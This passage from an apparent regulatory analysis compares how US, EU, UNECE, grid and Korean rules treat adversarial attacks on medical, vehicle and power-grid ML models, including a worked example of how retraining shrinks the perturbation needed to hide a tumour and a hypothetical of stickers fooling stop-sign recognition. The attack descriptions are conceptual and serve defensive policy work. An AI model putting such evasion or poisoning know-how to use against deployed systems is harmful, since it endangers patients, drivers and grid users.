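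*Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough* (Salih, Díaz and colleagues, 2026) screened 1,105 summaries from 2021 to 2025 and excluded 586 for lacking relevant evidence. It found evidence of robustness in 299 of the remaining 519, which is 58% of those analysed but only 27% of all those screened. Its definition of robustness was broad, and included missing data, noise and images from different machines. Most of the evidence concerned whether a device gives consistent results when someone repeats a measurement, which is useful to a doctor but doesn't involve an attacker.

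Safety results in general are scarce. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 devices cleared up to 2023, and 496 of their summaries (72%) included no results from a safety assessment.

The three reviews identify no summary that contains an adversarial test. None of the reviews was designed to count such tests, so a few summaries may include them. Manufacturers may also have run tests and kept the results confidential, since a summary leaves out trade secrets and much of the submission.

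The FDA's draft on AI devices would do little to change this. Its list of what to put in the public summary includes the type of model, the data and the statistical confidence of the predictions, but not the results of security tests. The draft's sample summary, for an imaginary heart-screening product, gives the product's sensitivity as 84% and breaks down the patients by age, race and hospital. Its only sentence on cybersecurity testing states that the company did the testing and provided the documents.

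Companies reasonably fear that a detailed description of a successful attack could help attackers, particularly if the company can't fix the model quickly. Robust accuracy at a stated limit reveals much less and would let a hospital compare two products, but a company with a poor figure has a commercial reason to keep it private.

### When evidence of a good process is enough

Security law doesn't require ordinary software to be perfect, so regulators have accepted evidence that a company analysed the threats, followed sound methods and tested its work. On this view, it would be inconsistent to demand more of a neural network just because researchers can always invent another attack.

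The argument is a convincing reason not to require proof, but a weaker reason not to require measurement. A manufacturer has full access to its own model and can run published attacks on it. The FDA already expects measurements in areas where proof is impossible. In the draft's sample summary, the company decided in advance that the lower end of the confidence interval for sensitivity must be at least 75%, then tested its product on 25,000 patients. A careful development process would not have been an acceptable substitute for that study.

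Unlike patients, however, attackers react to the product. A sensitivity of 84% should hold for similar patients next year, but accuracy under attack can fall as soon as someone publishes a better attack. A fixed pass mark would also encourage companies to choose weak attacks. The FDA's requests about penetration tests offer a practical alternative. If adversarial test reports also had to state who the testers were, what they knew about the defence, how long they had and which methods they used, reviewers could judge the results without a legal minimum. The 2026 guidance already allows for such a report because its list of tests isn't exhaustive.

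Tests are unlikely to trigger a hidden backdoor planted through data poisoning. A regulator assessing this risk may learn more from records of where the data came from, who could change them and how the company checked its suppliers than from any accuracy figure.

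## What happens when an approved model is retrained or found vulnerable

After approval, a manufacturer may retrain its model, or a researcher may find a new way to fool it. Under security law, companies are expected to patch reported flaws. But a manufacturer may be unable to remove a model's weakness with a patch, and a weakness it has reduced may return the next time it retrains the model.

### Fixing medical devices after sale

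Section 524B requires manufacturers of cyber devices, meaning devices that can connect to the internet, to disclose and patch vulnerabilities. Their plan must include coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a procedure for handling reports from outsiders such as researchers and for informing the people affected. The FDA also recommends regular security testing after release, for example once a year. These tests would be a good time to try newly published attacks on a model.

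The statute requires the manufacturer to fix "known unacceptable" vulnerabilities on a regular cycle that it can justify. It must fix critical vulnerabilities that could cause "uncontrolled risks" as soon as possible, outside that cycle.

In its 2016 guidance on security after sale, the FDA explains how to tell the two apart. The manufacturer rates how easily someone could exploit the vulnerability and how badly patients could be hurt, then decides whether the risk is controlled or uncontrolled. It generally doesn't have to report fixes for controlled risks. It must report uncontrolled ones under Part 806, the federal rules on corrections and removals of devices, but the FDA doesn't intend to enforce this if the manufacturer:

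- knows of no deaths or serious harm linked to the vulnerability
- tells customers within 30 days of learning about it, suggests interim protections and draws up a plan
- distributes a tested fix within 60 days
- takes part in an organisation through which companies share information about threats.

These rules suit models fairly well because they depend on harm to patients, not the type of flaw. The definition of a fix suits them less well. Under section 524B, the FDA considers an update or patch to be an action that "modifies device code". New weights probably qualify, since they arguably count as software. A warning to hospitals to reject unsigned scans would not qualify, although such measures count as remediation under the 2016 guidance if they reduce the risk enough.

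### The FDA's statement on algorithm changes

When a company submits a modified device for review, the FDA asks for less security information if the change is unlikely to affect cybersecurity. Its examples of such changes include "a change to an algorithm without change to architecture/software structure/connectivity". Retraining seems to fit this description because the new model can have the same layers, run in the same program and use the same network connections.

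The company can then refer to its earlier plan, provide the software inventory, and state whether the device has any critical vulnerabilities and whether the company has fixed any since the last authorisation. The FDA doesn't ask for a new threat model or new security tests. It does ask for the full documentation for changes such as a new encryption method or type of connection.

This makes sense for most software, since a better formula for calculating a dose doesn't open a network port. But retraining a model can change how easily an attacker can fool it, even if its accuracy improves.

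A very simple model shows why. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and reports a tumour if the total is above zero. Suppose an attacker can change each input by at most ε. The attacker can then reduce the total by at most ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, so hiding a tumour requires:

ε ≥ total ÷ sum of absolute weights

In this invented example, the original model relies on one input with a weight of 1. A scan with a tumour gives a total of 0.5, so an attacker needs to change the input by 0.5. After retraining on more data, the model also uses 100 faint details that it previously ignored, each with a weight of 0.05, and the absolute weights now add up to 6. The same scan gives a total of 0.9, so the model is further from a mistake on the unaltered image. But the attacker now needs to change each input by only 0.15, less than a third of the original 0.5.

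Real networks are far more complicated, and retraining can also make them harder to fool. Ordinary accuracy figures don't show whether a retrained network has become easier or harder to fool. Retraining also gives an attacker another chance to poison the training data.

The FDA's statement that algorithm changes are "in general" unlikely to affect cybersecurity is hard to reconcile with its 2025 draft on AI devices, which lists evasion and poisoning as cybersecurity threats. The FDA may not have had retraining in mind. The statement is only a generalization, and the FDA says it will consider known security concerns whatever the change, so a reviewer who knows about a published attack can still ask about it. The FDA could remove the doubt by stating in the final AI guidance that retraining may affect cybersecurity.

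### Predetermined change control plans

The FDA may never review many retrained models. The Congressional Research Service explains that, under US device law, the FDA mostly assesses a product at one point in time, on the assumption that it will stay largely the same. Significant changes usually need a new submission. In 2022 Congress created an exception, the predetermined change control plan, in which a manufacturer describes future changes. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission.

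The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, reissued August 2025), explains how to write such a plan for an AI device. The plan lists the changes the manufacturer intends to make, describes how it will develop, test and release each one, and assesses their benefits and risks.

A plan can require a robustness retest. The law lets the FDA demand performance requirements for changes made under a plan, so the agency could insist that every retrained model reach a stated accuracy under a particular attack. In the 2024 text, the FDA expects a changed device to keep meeting any existing specifications that the change might affect. The manufacturer should compare the changed device with the original and previous versions, and should not release it if it fails a test and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure. These rules lead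 to a retest if robustness is one of the specifications, but the plan need not mention robustness if the manufacturer never specified it.

The FDA's suggested questions for manufacturers cover how the company will prevent malicious additions to the training data, which "challenging cases" it will test, how it will validate cybersecurity when it releases an update, and whether it can return devices to an earlier version. None of them mentions an adversarial test. In one of the FDA's examples, a company retrains a patient monitor to reduce false alarms while keeping its sensitivity within a set margin of the original. The new model could meet both criteria and still be easier to fool with adversarial inputs than the original.

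A retest would have legal force once it was in an authorised plan. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, warn that a company that departs from its plan may be selling an adulterated or misbranded device. This gives the FDA a practical way to make robustness testing binding, one product at a time. It also discourages companies from volunteering to meet a robustness figure, since doing so gives them a duty their competitors may not have.

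Automatic updates would make retesting more important. The FDA is willing to consider plans that let devices change without human review, or that let each hospital's version adapt to local patients. If a model learns from one hospital's data, someone who can tamper with those data may be able to poison that hospital's version. A researcher who finds a weakness in one version may not know whether the others share it.

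Other countries may adopt similar plans. According to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*, an international forum of device regulators finalised principles for such plans in August 2026, and the principles cover only software changes.

### Vehicle updates and yearly reports

Under R155, carmakers must continually monitor for attacks and vulnerabilities, including on cars already on the road, and be able to detect attacks from vehicle data and logs. They must deal with threats that need a response "within a reasonable timeframe", which UNECE doesn't define in days. At least once a year, they must report their monitoring results to the approval authority and confirm that their protections still work. The authority can order improvements, and can withdraw a carmaker's CSMS certificate if its reports or responses are inadequate.

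Logs are less useful for detecting evasion than intrusion, because if stickers on a sign cause a car's model to miss it, the log may show only that no sign was detected. The manufacturer is more likely to learn about the weakness from a researcher.

A separate rule, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), covers software updates. It requires carmakers to have an update management system, and according to the software company itemis, they must assess whether each update affects the vehicle's approval or requires an extension. This applies to updates made in a workshop as well as over the air. An identification number links the car's software to its approvals, which should help an authority tell which version of a retrained sign reader a car is running.

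Neither regulation clearly requires the carmaker to test that version's robustness. R155 requires the carmaker to notify the authority of changes that affect the vehicle's cybersecurity performance or the documents behind its approval. The authority can then accept the change or require more tests. If a carmaker's approval file includes results from tests with stickers, retraining makes those results out of date and the carmaker should notify the authority. This puts a greater burden on carmakers that ran such tests than on those that didn't, since the latter have no results to update.

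### Grid changes and incident reports

CIP-010 requires grid companies to record the configuration of their high- and medium-impact systems, including operating systems, installed software, network ports and security patches. They must authorise any change to that configuration and check that it doesn't weaken the protections required by CIP-005 and CIP-007. For high-impact systems, they must also look for unauthorised changes at least every 35 days and investigate any they find, according to Texas RE, which monitors compliance in the Texas grid region.

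The company could put a retrained forecasting model into use without having to test the model itself. If it records the forecasting program by version number and keeps the weights in a separate data file, it may conclude that new weights don't change the configuration. Even if it records the weights, it has to check only that the network and computer protections still work.

The utility must also verify the source and integrity of new operating systems, commercial or open-source applications, and security patches, if it has a way to do so (Ferris, 2025, *CIP-010-4 R1*). The list omits custom software, so a model that the utility retrains itself may not need this check.

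CIP-008 requires a company to notify the industry's information-sharing centre and CISA within one hour of determining that an attack has compromised or disrupted a system covered by the standard. For an attempted attack, the deadline is the end of the next day. These deadlines start only when the company recognises an attack, and a weakness that nobody has used does not count as an incident.

### Whether vulnerability databases list model weaknesses

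Companies often learn about flaws from public databases. The FDA recommends that a device maker's plan cover the US National Vulnerability Database and CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited.

The databases do contain some model weaknesses. CVE-2019-20634 describes how an attacker could copy the model behind Proofpoint's email filter using scores in message headers, then write emails that the filter would rate more favourably. CVE-2025-32711 covers a prompt injection flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. The Common Weakness Enumeration, a catalogue of types of flaw, has an entry for recognition systems that can't handle adversarial inputs.

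An entry in a vulnerability database normally describes a flaw in a particular product, but many attacks work on whole families of models. In 2020 the CERT Coordination Center, a US security organisation, warned that classifiers trained in the usual way are generally vulnerable to attacks that make them misclassify inputs. A hospital can't tell from such a broad warning whether its own tumour detector is at risk. A device maker that relies on these databases could therefore miss the research most relevant to its model.

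### One researcher, three models

Suppose a researcher finds input patterns that reliably fool three models in everyday use. The first is faint enough for a radiologist to overlook and makes a classifier miss tumours. The second is a set of stickers that keeps a car with automated driving from recognising stop signs. The third is a series of small changes to weather data that makes a grid company's forecast too low, and that forecast directly controls power stations. The researcher privately tells the device maker, the carmaker and the grid company, and knows of no real attacks.

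| | Medical device in the US | Car under R155 | Grid company under the CIP standards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who must be told | Customers, and the FDA unless the company meets the four conditions | The approval authority | Nobody, until there is an attack or an attempt |
| By when | 30 days for customers if the risk is uncontrolled | In the yearly report, or sooner "if relevant" | One hour after recognising a successful attack |
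| Deadline for a fix | 60 days to avoid a report to the FDA; otherwise as soon as possible | A "reasonable timeframe" | None for this weakness |
| What counts as a fix | A code change, or another measure that makes the risk acceptable | Any measure that reduces the risk enough | The company's decision |
| Easiest way out | Rating the risk as controlled | Arguing that stickers aren't a cyber threat | Pointing out that no incident has occurred |

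The device maker has the clearest deadlines, but they depend on its own rating of the risk. The harm is severe because a missed tumour could be fatal. The company might still argue for a lower rating on the grounds that few people can alter a scan before it reaches the hospital. That argument weakened when the researcher produced a pattern that anyone can copy.

Sixty days is also a short time to retrain and validate a diagnostic model. If the new model needs a 510(k) review, the FDA aims to decide within 90 days of review time. The company could avoid that wait if its change control plan already allowed it to add newly reported attacks to its training data. The company couldn't describe an unknown attack, but it could specify how to test the retrained model and what result would be good enough. The FDA might find this too open-ended, because it wants plans to contain a limited number of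 specific changes.

Under R155, the carmaker has more freedom over timing, but if it sells the same car in the United States, it must tell NHTSA within five working days of deciding that the car has a safety defect. American law could therefore lead to a recall even without a cybersecurity approval rule. First, though, the company would have to accept, or NHTSA would have to establish, that failing to recognise an altered sign is a defect.

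The grid company has no duty to tell anyone about the weakness, and the CIP standards don't require the model's supplier to do so either. Other utilities may therefore keep using the same model without knowing about the problem.

### Filters, monitoring and withdrawal as fixes

A defender of the existing rules could reply that a fix doesn't have to repair the model. R155 defines a mitigation as a measure "that is reducing risk", and the FDA accepts controls outside the device if they make the risk to patients acceptable. In one FDA example, a manufacturer without a patch tells hospitals to disconnect a device from their networks. This controls the risk while the company works on a patch, though disconnection isn't viable long term.

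The device maker in the example could add a filter that rejects scans with the researcher's pattern, or require outside clinics to sign their scans. The carmaker could check the camera's output against a map. The grid company could make the forecast advisory again, so that an operator has to approve any change in a power station's output. All of these are faster than making the model robust, and security engineers use similar measures when they can't patch ordinary software immediately.

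The reply is convincing for measures that remove the attacker's access or limit what the model can do. It is weaker for a filter that recognises one pattern, because the researcher or an attacker can look for another that gets through. The company should test the filter with an adaptive attack before telling customers that the risk is under control. Monitoring helps only if an attack looks different from an ordinary error and someone can respond before harm occurs.

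Withdrawing the function is the surest fix, but if the classifier finds tumours that radiologists miss, switching it off could harm more patients than a rare attack would. The FDA says that a control should not create more risk to the device's safety or performance than the original vulnerability did. Drivers lose little when a carmaker withdraws a sign reader that only shows a symbol on the dashboard. In a car that drives itself, withdrawal may take away the feature the customer paid for, so the carmaker has a strong commercial reason to choose a filter instead.

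Retraining can undo a repair to the model, and a filter designed for the old version may not protect the new one. A company that tests every later version with the researcher's attack pattern and new variations of it would notice if the weakness came back. Regulators could ask for these tests without setting a general robustness standard, because the company already has the pattern and knows that it once worked.

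## What AI-specific laws require and where they give way to sector rules

Unlike the binding rules for medical devices, vehicles and power grids described so far, Article 15 of the EU AI Act mentions data poisoning and adversarial examples. It applies directly to many medical devices and some grid software, but only indirectly to cars.

### Article 15, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph 1 of the AI Act's Article 15 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance in these respects throughout the system's life (European Commission, *Article 15*). A company whose retrained model is as accurate as the old one but much easier to fool would struggle to meet the consistency requirement. That requirement is stricter than the FDA's view that algorithm changes are generally unlikely to affect security. The word "appropriate" leaves room to give up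 some resistance to attack for better accuracy on ordinary scans, which DIGITALEUROPE feared the Act would not allow.

Paragraph 2 tells the Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy and robustness. It sets no deadline and requires nothing of companies.

Under paragraph 3, the instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and how the company measured it. Article 13, on information for users, requires the instructions to also include the levels of robustness and cybersecurity that the company tested and that users can expect. A hospital should therefore learn more from these instructions than from an FDA summary. But the company chooses the test, so the maker of the hypothetical tumour classifier could report high accuracy under random noise without having tried an adaptive attack.

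Paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, for example through backups. If a model keeps learning after sale, its developer must also limit the risk that biased outputs become training data. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that machine-learning researchers distinguish adversarial from non-adversarial causes of unexpected outputs, and that non-adversarial robustness often concerns shifts in the data. Paragraph 4 covers mostly accidental problems, so it fits the non-adversarial kind. The Act deals with attacks in paragraph 5, under cybersecurity. The benchmarks in paragraph 2 might therefore leave out attacks, unless the Commission treats resistance to them as another "relevant" performance measure.

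Paragraph 5 requires systems to be resilient when unauthorised third parties try to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The technical solutions must suit the circumstances and the risks. "Where appropriate", they must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for:

- data poisoning
- model poisoning, meaning tampering with pretrained components
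- adversarial examples, or model evasion
- confidentiality attacks
- model flaws.

The words "where appropriate" apply only to the measures, so a company can leave out adversarial training if it has a good reason, but it still has to show that its system is resilient enough. The weak point, as in a vehicle threat analysis, is that the company makes the first judgement about which risks matter.

The text covers the sticker on the road sign much more clearly than R155 does. It defines adversarial examples as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which doesn't require the attacker to break into anything. A mark made on a patient's skin before a photograph would also count. Confidentiality attacks should include membership inference, which FDA reviewers mostly leave to privacy law. The paragraph doesn't mention prompt injection, but its definition of adversarial examples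 covers hidden text that makes a model overlook a cancer.

Insiders are a harder case. A doctor who alters scans to support false insurance claims has permission to use the system, so a manufacturer could argue that the doctor is not an unauthorised third party.

### Dates and exemptions for older products

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Digital Omnibus on AI, contains the current dates for the EU AI Act. The Act lists high-risk uses, such as electricity supply, in Annex III and product laws in Annex I.

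| | Medical device | Car | Grid safety component |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Place in the AI Act | Annex I, Section A | Annex I, Section B | Annex III |
| How Article 15 applies | Directly | Through future vehicle rules | Directly |
| Start date | 2 August 2028 | None | 2 December 2027 |
| Who checks before sale | A notified body | An approval authority, once there are rules to check | The supplier itself |

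The EU postponed the duties because standards and national authorities weren't ready. The Commission had proposed to start the countdown to them only after confirming that standards and other compliance tools were available, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, chose fixed dates instead. Article 15 will therefore apply even if the standard that explains it is late.

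Many products will be exempt at first. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the start date, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. A company could launch a tumour classifier in July 2028 and sell it for years under this exemption. The text doesn't settle whether retraining counts as a change of design. If retraining doesn't count, a company could keep replacing the model's weights without losing the exemption. Systems meant for public authorities, which may include devices made for some public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

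### Medical devices

A medical device that is an AI system, or has one as a safety component, is high-risk only if device law requires a notified body to assess it, which leaves out the lowest-risk devices.

The notified body checks compliance with Article 15 as part of its ordinary assessment of the device. The Omnibus keeps several of the notified body's powers from Annex VII of the Act, and these may matter more for robustness than the wording of Article 15. The notified body can access the training and test data where it needs them. It can ask the manufacturer for more tests, and must run its own if the manufacturer's are unsatisfactory. If all other reasonable means fail, it can access the trained model, including its parameters. If the training data don't meet the Act's requirements, the manufacturer must retrain the model before applying again.

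An assessor with these powers could run an adaptive attack with full knowledge of the model, instead of relying on the manufacturer's reports, as FDA reviewers mostly do. But the powers are useful only if notified bodies can find people who can design such attacks.

Notified bodies that already assess devices may check compliance with the AI Act under certain conditions. A recital limits this arrangement to 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it ends about six months before the duties for devices begin. These bodies must apply for designation under the Act itself by 28 January 2028.

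The main guidance on how the two laws fit together is MDCG 2025-6, which the Medical Device Coordination Group and the EU's AI Board issued in June 2025. It isn't binding, and it predates the Omnibus, so its dates are now wrong. It treats the laws as complementary and lets manufacturers put the evidence for both in one technical file. A manufacturer could add poisoning and evasion attacks to its existing risk analysis instead of starting a second one. The guidance doesn't set a level of robustness. The Commission must publish further guidelines by 1 August 2027 on combining the Act's risk and quality management with the systems that product laws already require.

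The Omnibus also lets the Commission limit specific AI Act duties, including Article 15, for products under Section A. It can do this only where the product law offers equivalent or better protection and the limit does not reduce the Act's overall level of protection. The Commission must adopt the detailed rules by 2 August 2027, and Parliament or the Council can block them.

Limiting Article 15 for medical devices on this basis would be hard to justify. Device law has general duties on information security and unauthorised access, but no equivalent to the list of attacks in paragraph 5. In a recital, the European Union also describes poor robustness and "vulnerabilities to attacks by third parties" as risks specific to AI, and says the Act addresses them without duplicating product law. The case for limiting paperwork duties is stronger because they overlap more.

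Moving medical devices to Section B would have a much larger effect. The revision of device law has passed Parliament's health committee, but the full Parliament and the Council must still agree to it. If they adopt the move and it takes effect before August 2028, Article 15 may never apply directly to a medical device. Requirements for robustness to attack would then come from the existing device rules and whatever the Commission adds to them.

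### Cars and the example of machinery

Products under Section B are subject to the Act's rule for classifying systems as high-risk, a new article on real-world testing and some final provisions, but not to Article 15. The final provisions amend older product laws so that the Commission must take the high-risk requirements "into account" when it writes certain new rules about AI safety components. This obligation has applied since 27 July 2026.

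For cars, the instruction is weak. The Commission must consider Article 15 if it writes such a rule, but it has no deadline for writing one. A recital says only that sector laws will include corresponding requirements "in due course". The Commission could consider Article 15 and still choose a milder rule. The EU can't change R155 on its own, so to cover attacks against driving models it would have to add a rule to its own vehicle law or persuade the other members of the UN forum to change R155.

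The Omnibus gives a firmer instruction for machinery. It moved machinery from Section A to Section B, but it requires the Commission to add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the machinery regulation. These requirements must reflect the relevant parts of the AI Act, including Article 15, and offer a consistent level of protection. They must apply by 2 August 2028. Until the machinery regulation has its own AI standards, manufacturers can rely on those written for the AI Act.

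A move to Section B therefore doesn't have to weaken the robustness duty. DIGITALEUROPE would have a good case that the duty survives if the EU gave medical devices the same terms as machinery. But if the EU gave them the same terms as cars, critics would be right to have warned that safeguards would have no guaranteed date or scope.

The new article on testing could help carmakers prepare. Member states may let companies test Section B products in real-world conditions for compliance with Articles 8 to 15. A carmaker could test how its cars respond to altered signs on a public road, under a plan agreed with the authority. Such testing is optional for both member states and carmakers.

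### Grid software

Annex III covers AI systems that suppliers intend as safety components in the supply of electricity and other utility services. The duties fall mainly on the supplier, which the American CIP standards don't regulate. A national authority can fine a supplier that breaches its Annex III duties up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Utilities have lighter duties as users, such as following the instructions, arranging human oversight and, where they control the input data, making sure that the data are relevant and representative.

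However, fewer models may qualify than the words "electricity supply" suggest. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a safety component is one whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or whose failure would endanger them. A system used only for aims such as optimising performance or improving efficiency doesn't count unless its failure would endanger health and safety. According to its recitals, the supplier determines the system's intended purpose.

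In the earlier example, an attacker corrupts a demand forecast through weather data. If the forecasting system only advises an operator, the supplier will probably describe it as an efficiency tool, and an authority may have trouble proving otherwise. If it directly controls power stations, its failure could contribute to a blackout and endanger people who depend on electrical medical equipment, so the supplier would have difficulty keeping it outside the AI Act. The result resembles that of NERC's 15-minute test, although the AI Act's test depends on the danger rather than how quickly it arises.

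Models that detect intruders on the grid, such as Hoque and colleagues' attack detector, probably do not have to meet Article 15. Under a recital to the original Act, components used solely for cybersecurity do not count as safety components of critical infrastructure.

The supplier of a grid system has the same legal duty as the supplier of a medical device, but no notified body checks the grid system before sale. The supplier assesses its own product, prepares the technical documentation and declares that it complies. An authority can investigate afterwards, but a weak robustness test might go unnoticed until something goes wrong.

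### The Cyber Resilience Act as a route to compliance

The Cyber Resilience Act is the EU's general security law for products with digital elements, which include most software and connected hardware. Its main duties apply from 11 December 2027. Under its Article 12, a high-risk AI system can count as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act. The Omnibus has copied this rule into the AI Act to make it easier to find.

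The rule has three conditions. The product must meet the Cyber Resilience Act's essential security requirements, and so must the manufacturer's processes for handling vulnerabilities. The manufacturer must also demonstrate in its declaration of conformity the level of protection that Article 15 requires. A supplier that has dealt only with passwords, encryption and updates meets the first two conditions at best. It must still show that it has dealt with poisoning and evasion where relevant, so the rule mostly saves suppliers from proving the same thing twice.

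In practice, an authority might accept a declaration without checking whether it covers attacks on the model. The standards that support the Cyber Resilience Act are new and deal mainly with conventional products. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* reports that the first came out on 18 November 2026. An authority that treated compliance with such a standard as proof that a model resists evasion would be making the same mistake as one that relied on a penetration test.

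The rule also doesn't apply to most of the products discussed here, because the Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices and vehicles that have their own EU security rules. It is mainly relevant to grid software, and it doesn't affect the AI Act's requirements for accuracy or for withstanding accidental errors.

### What the Act leaves to standards

Article 15 doesn't define an appropriate level of cybersecurity, so companies need a standard that specifies what to do. If a company follows a harmonised standard whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal, authorities presume that the company meets the requirements the standard covers.

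The standards for high-risk AI are late. The Commission requested them from the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, and the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). By October 2026, only one of the requested standards, on quality management, had been published.

The cybersecurity standard meant to support Article 15(5), CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026), is still a draft. It went out for comment in May 2026, and DIN (2026), the German standards body, took comments until 15 July. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, still listed the standard as under development that month. Publication is planned for 12 January 2027.

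The draft is much more specific than any of the sector rules. A company first describes the system's circumstances, vulnerabilities, threats and risks. It then chooses measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each of the five problems in Article 15(5). For evasion, a separate part on adversarial testing covers how to identify relevant attacks, design the tests and decide how much to assume the attacker knows. Having to set that assumption could discourage companies from testing only against an attacker who knows nothing about the defence. The draft also has clauses on testing resistance to poisoning and on the events that trigger new tests. The clause on triggering events could settle whether a company must retest after retraining.

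The CEN-CENELEC standard probably won't set a pass mark for each product. CEN-CENELEC promises "objective criteria" for deciding whether a solution is adequate, but the clause on acceptance criteria takes up less than a page, and the standard covers everything from toys to tumour classifiers. If a technique isn't reasonably attainable, the company can use another measure and justify it in its documentation. This flexibility is sensible because published defences have a poor record, but a notified body will have to judge the justification, much as an FDA reviewer does now.

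The draft standard prEN 18282 leaves conventional security to other standards, so a device maker would need to combine it with its existing work on networks and updates. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the Omnibus now requires the Commission to request unified standards covering both the AI Act and existing product laws, so that companies have one set to follow. These will take more time because they are supposed to build on AI Act standards that mostly don't exist yet.

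The first edition of prEN 18282 may also contain known weaknesses. To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in 2025 that certain AI standards could skip the final vote if the response to the draft was positive. Comments on the draft are then held until the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). If prEN 18282 skips the final vote, manufacturers could rely for some time on a testing clause that permits weak attacks, even if an expert has already pointed out the problem.

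The European Commission will also review each published standard against the Act before submitting it for the Official Journal, according to its *General FAQ*. Outsiders may find the process hard to follow. DIN charges at least €149.80 for the draft, and in November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to be more open about how these standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

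ETSI, Europe's telecommunications standards body, moved faster and published EN 304 223 around the start of 2026. The standard sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems from design to end of life. It grew out of a British government code of practice and addresses threats such as data poisoning and indirect prompt injection. Manufacturers can use it now, and an authority might accept it as evidence of good practice. But the Commission's request for AI Act standards went to CEN and CENELEC, and following EN 304 223 doesn't create a presumption that a product meets Article 15.

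### AI laws in the United States and South Korea

The United States has no federal counterpart to Article 15. Bills in Congress have tended to target the most powerful general models. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which two senators introduced in September 2025, would require developers of such models to join a federal testing programme. A tumour classifier or a road-sign reader uses far too little computing power to be covered.

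State AI laws mostly address problems other than robustness. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and protect unreleased model weights from theft. Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, dealt with discrimination in decisions such as hiring and health care, and exempted certain systems that a federal agency such as the FDA had approved. The Texas law that took effect in January 2026 bans AI developed for certain harmful purposes. It gives companies a defence if they find a violation through adversarial testing, which encourages testing but doesn't require it.

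California's vehicle rules come closer to imposing a security duty than any of these AI laws. Its 2018 rules for driverless cars required manufacturers to certify that their vehicles met industry standards for dealing with cyberattacks, intrusions and false control commands. A sticker on a sign is not usually considered any of these, so the rules have the same problem as R155.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, covers all three sectors because its category of "high-impact" AI includes medical devices, energy supply and transport. For these systems, companies must have a risk management plan, explain results where technically possible, protect users, provide human oversight and keep records. An official could ask why a plan ignores data poisoning, but unlike Article 15 of the EU AI Act, the law doesn't list attacks on models. A separate safety duty applies only to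 models trained with very large amounts of computing power.

The Korean law gives way to sector rules too. If a company has already taken equivalent measures under another law, it counts as having met its high-impact duties. For a medical device, the device regulator's security review may therefore still be the practical test of robustness. The maximum fine is only 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the government has promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes any fines.

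## Which route is faster and which covers more

TÜV AI.Lab expects writing AI duties into each sector's law to leave a gap of at least five years, while DIGITALEUROPE expects hardly any delay. The history of the existing rules is a better guide than either forecast, but the answer depends on which date is used.

### Four dates for each rule

The table gives four dates for each rule, with a dash where there isn't one.

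| Rule | Text names attacks on models | Binding duty reaches them | Someone checks evidence about them | Failure has a consequence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Section 524B | January 2025, in draft guidance | March 2023 | By 2026, in reviewers' questions | — |
| R155 | — | 2021, for attacks through the car's own systems | — | — |
| R185 | Published summaries mention only cybersecurity in general | End of January 2027 at the earliest | — | — |
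| CIP standards | — | First standards approved in 2008, for break-ins only | — | — |
| Article 15 | July 2024 | December 2027 for grid software, August 2028 for medical devices | By August 2028 for medical devices | — |

The AI Act was the first to name the attacks in binding law. Its draft also came first, since the Commission's proposal of April 2021 listed data poisoning and adversarial examples almost four years before the FDA's draft did. But a company that wants to sell a tumour classifier today may get questions about poisoning from an FDA reviewer, while Article 15 won't apply to its product for another 20 months.

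Section 524B took effect three months after Congress passed it, but the FDA took almost two more years to publish a list of attacks on models. In the meantime, companies had a duty to make their devices secure but little official help in applying it to a model. The EU published its list before its duty takes effect, and has now given device makers four years' notice. They can use the time to prepare, but nobody can penalise them under Article 15 for waiting.

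The early dates for R155 and the CIP standards are weak evidence that these routes are faster. Both cover models only because models are software, and it isn't clear when, if ever, an authority or auditor first examined a model's resistance to attack under either.

The UN vehicle forum voted for R185 in June 2026, but it isn't binding yet because governments have six months to object. The UN notified them on 30 July (United Nations, 2026), so R185 can take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the parties disagree. UN News had expected it to enter into force about a month after the vote. A country can also accept R185 but give notice that it won't apply it from the date it takes effect.

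### How quickly each body revises its texts

The FDA issued final versions of its premarket cybersecurity guidance in September 2023, June 2025 and February 2026. The version replaced in 2023 dated from 2014, according to RAPS's *FDA replaces cybersecurity guidance for medical devices, again* (2025). The 2025 version took 15 months from draft to publication. A consultant quoted by RAPS welcomed that version's separate chapter on cyber devices, which came more than two years after section 524B took effect.

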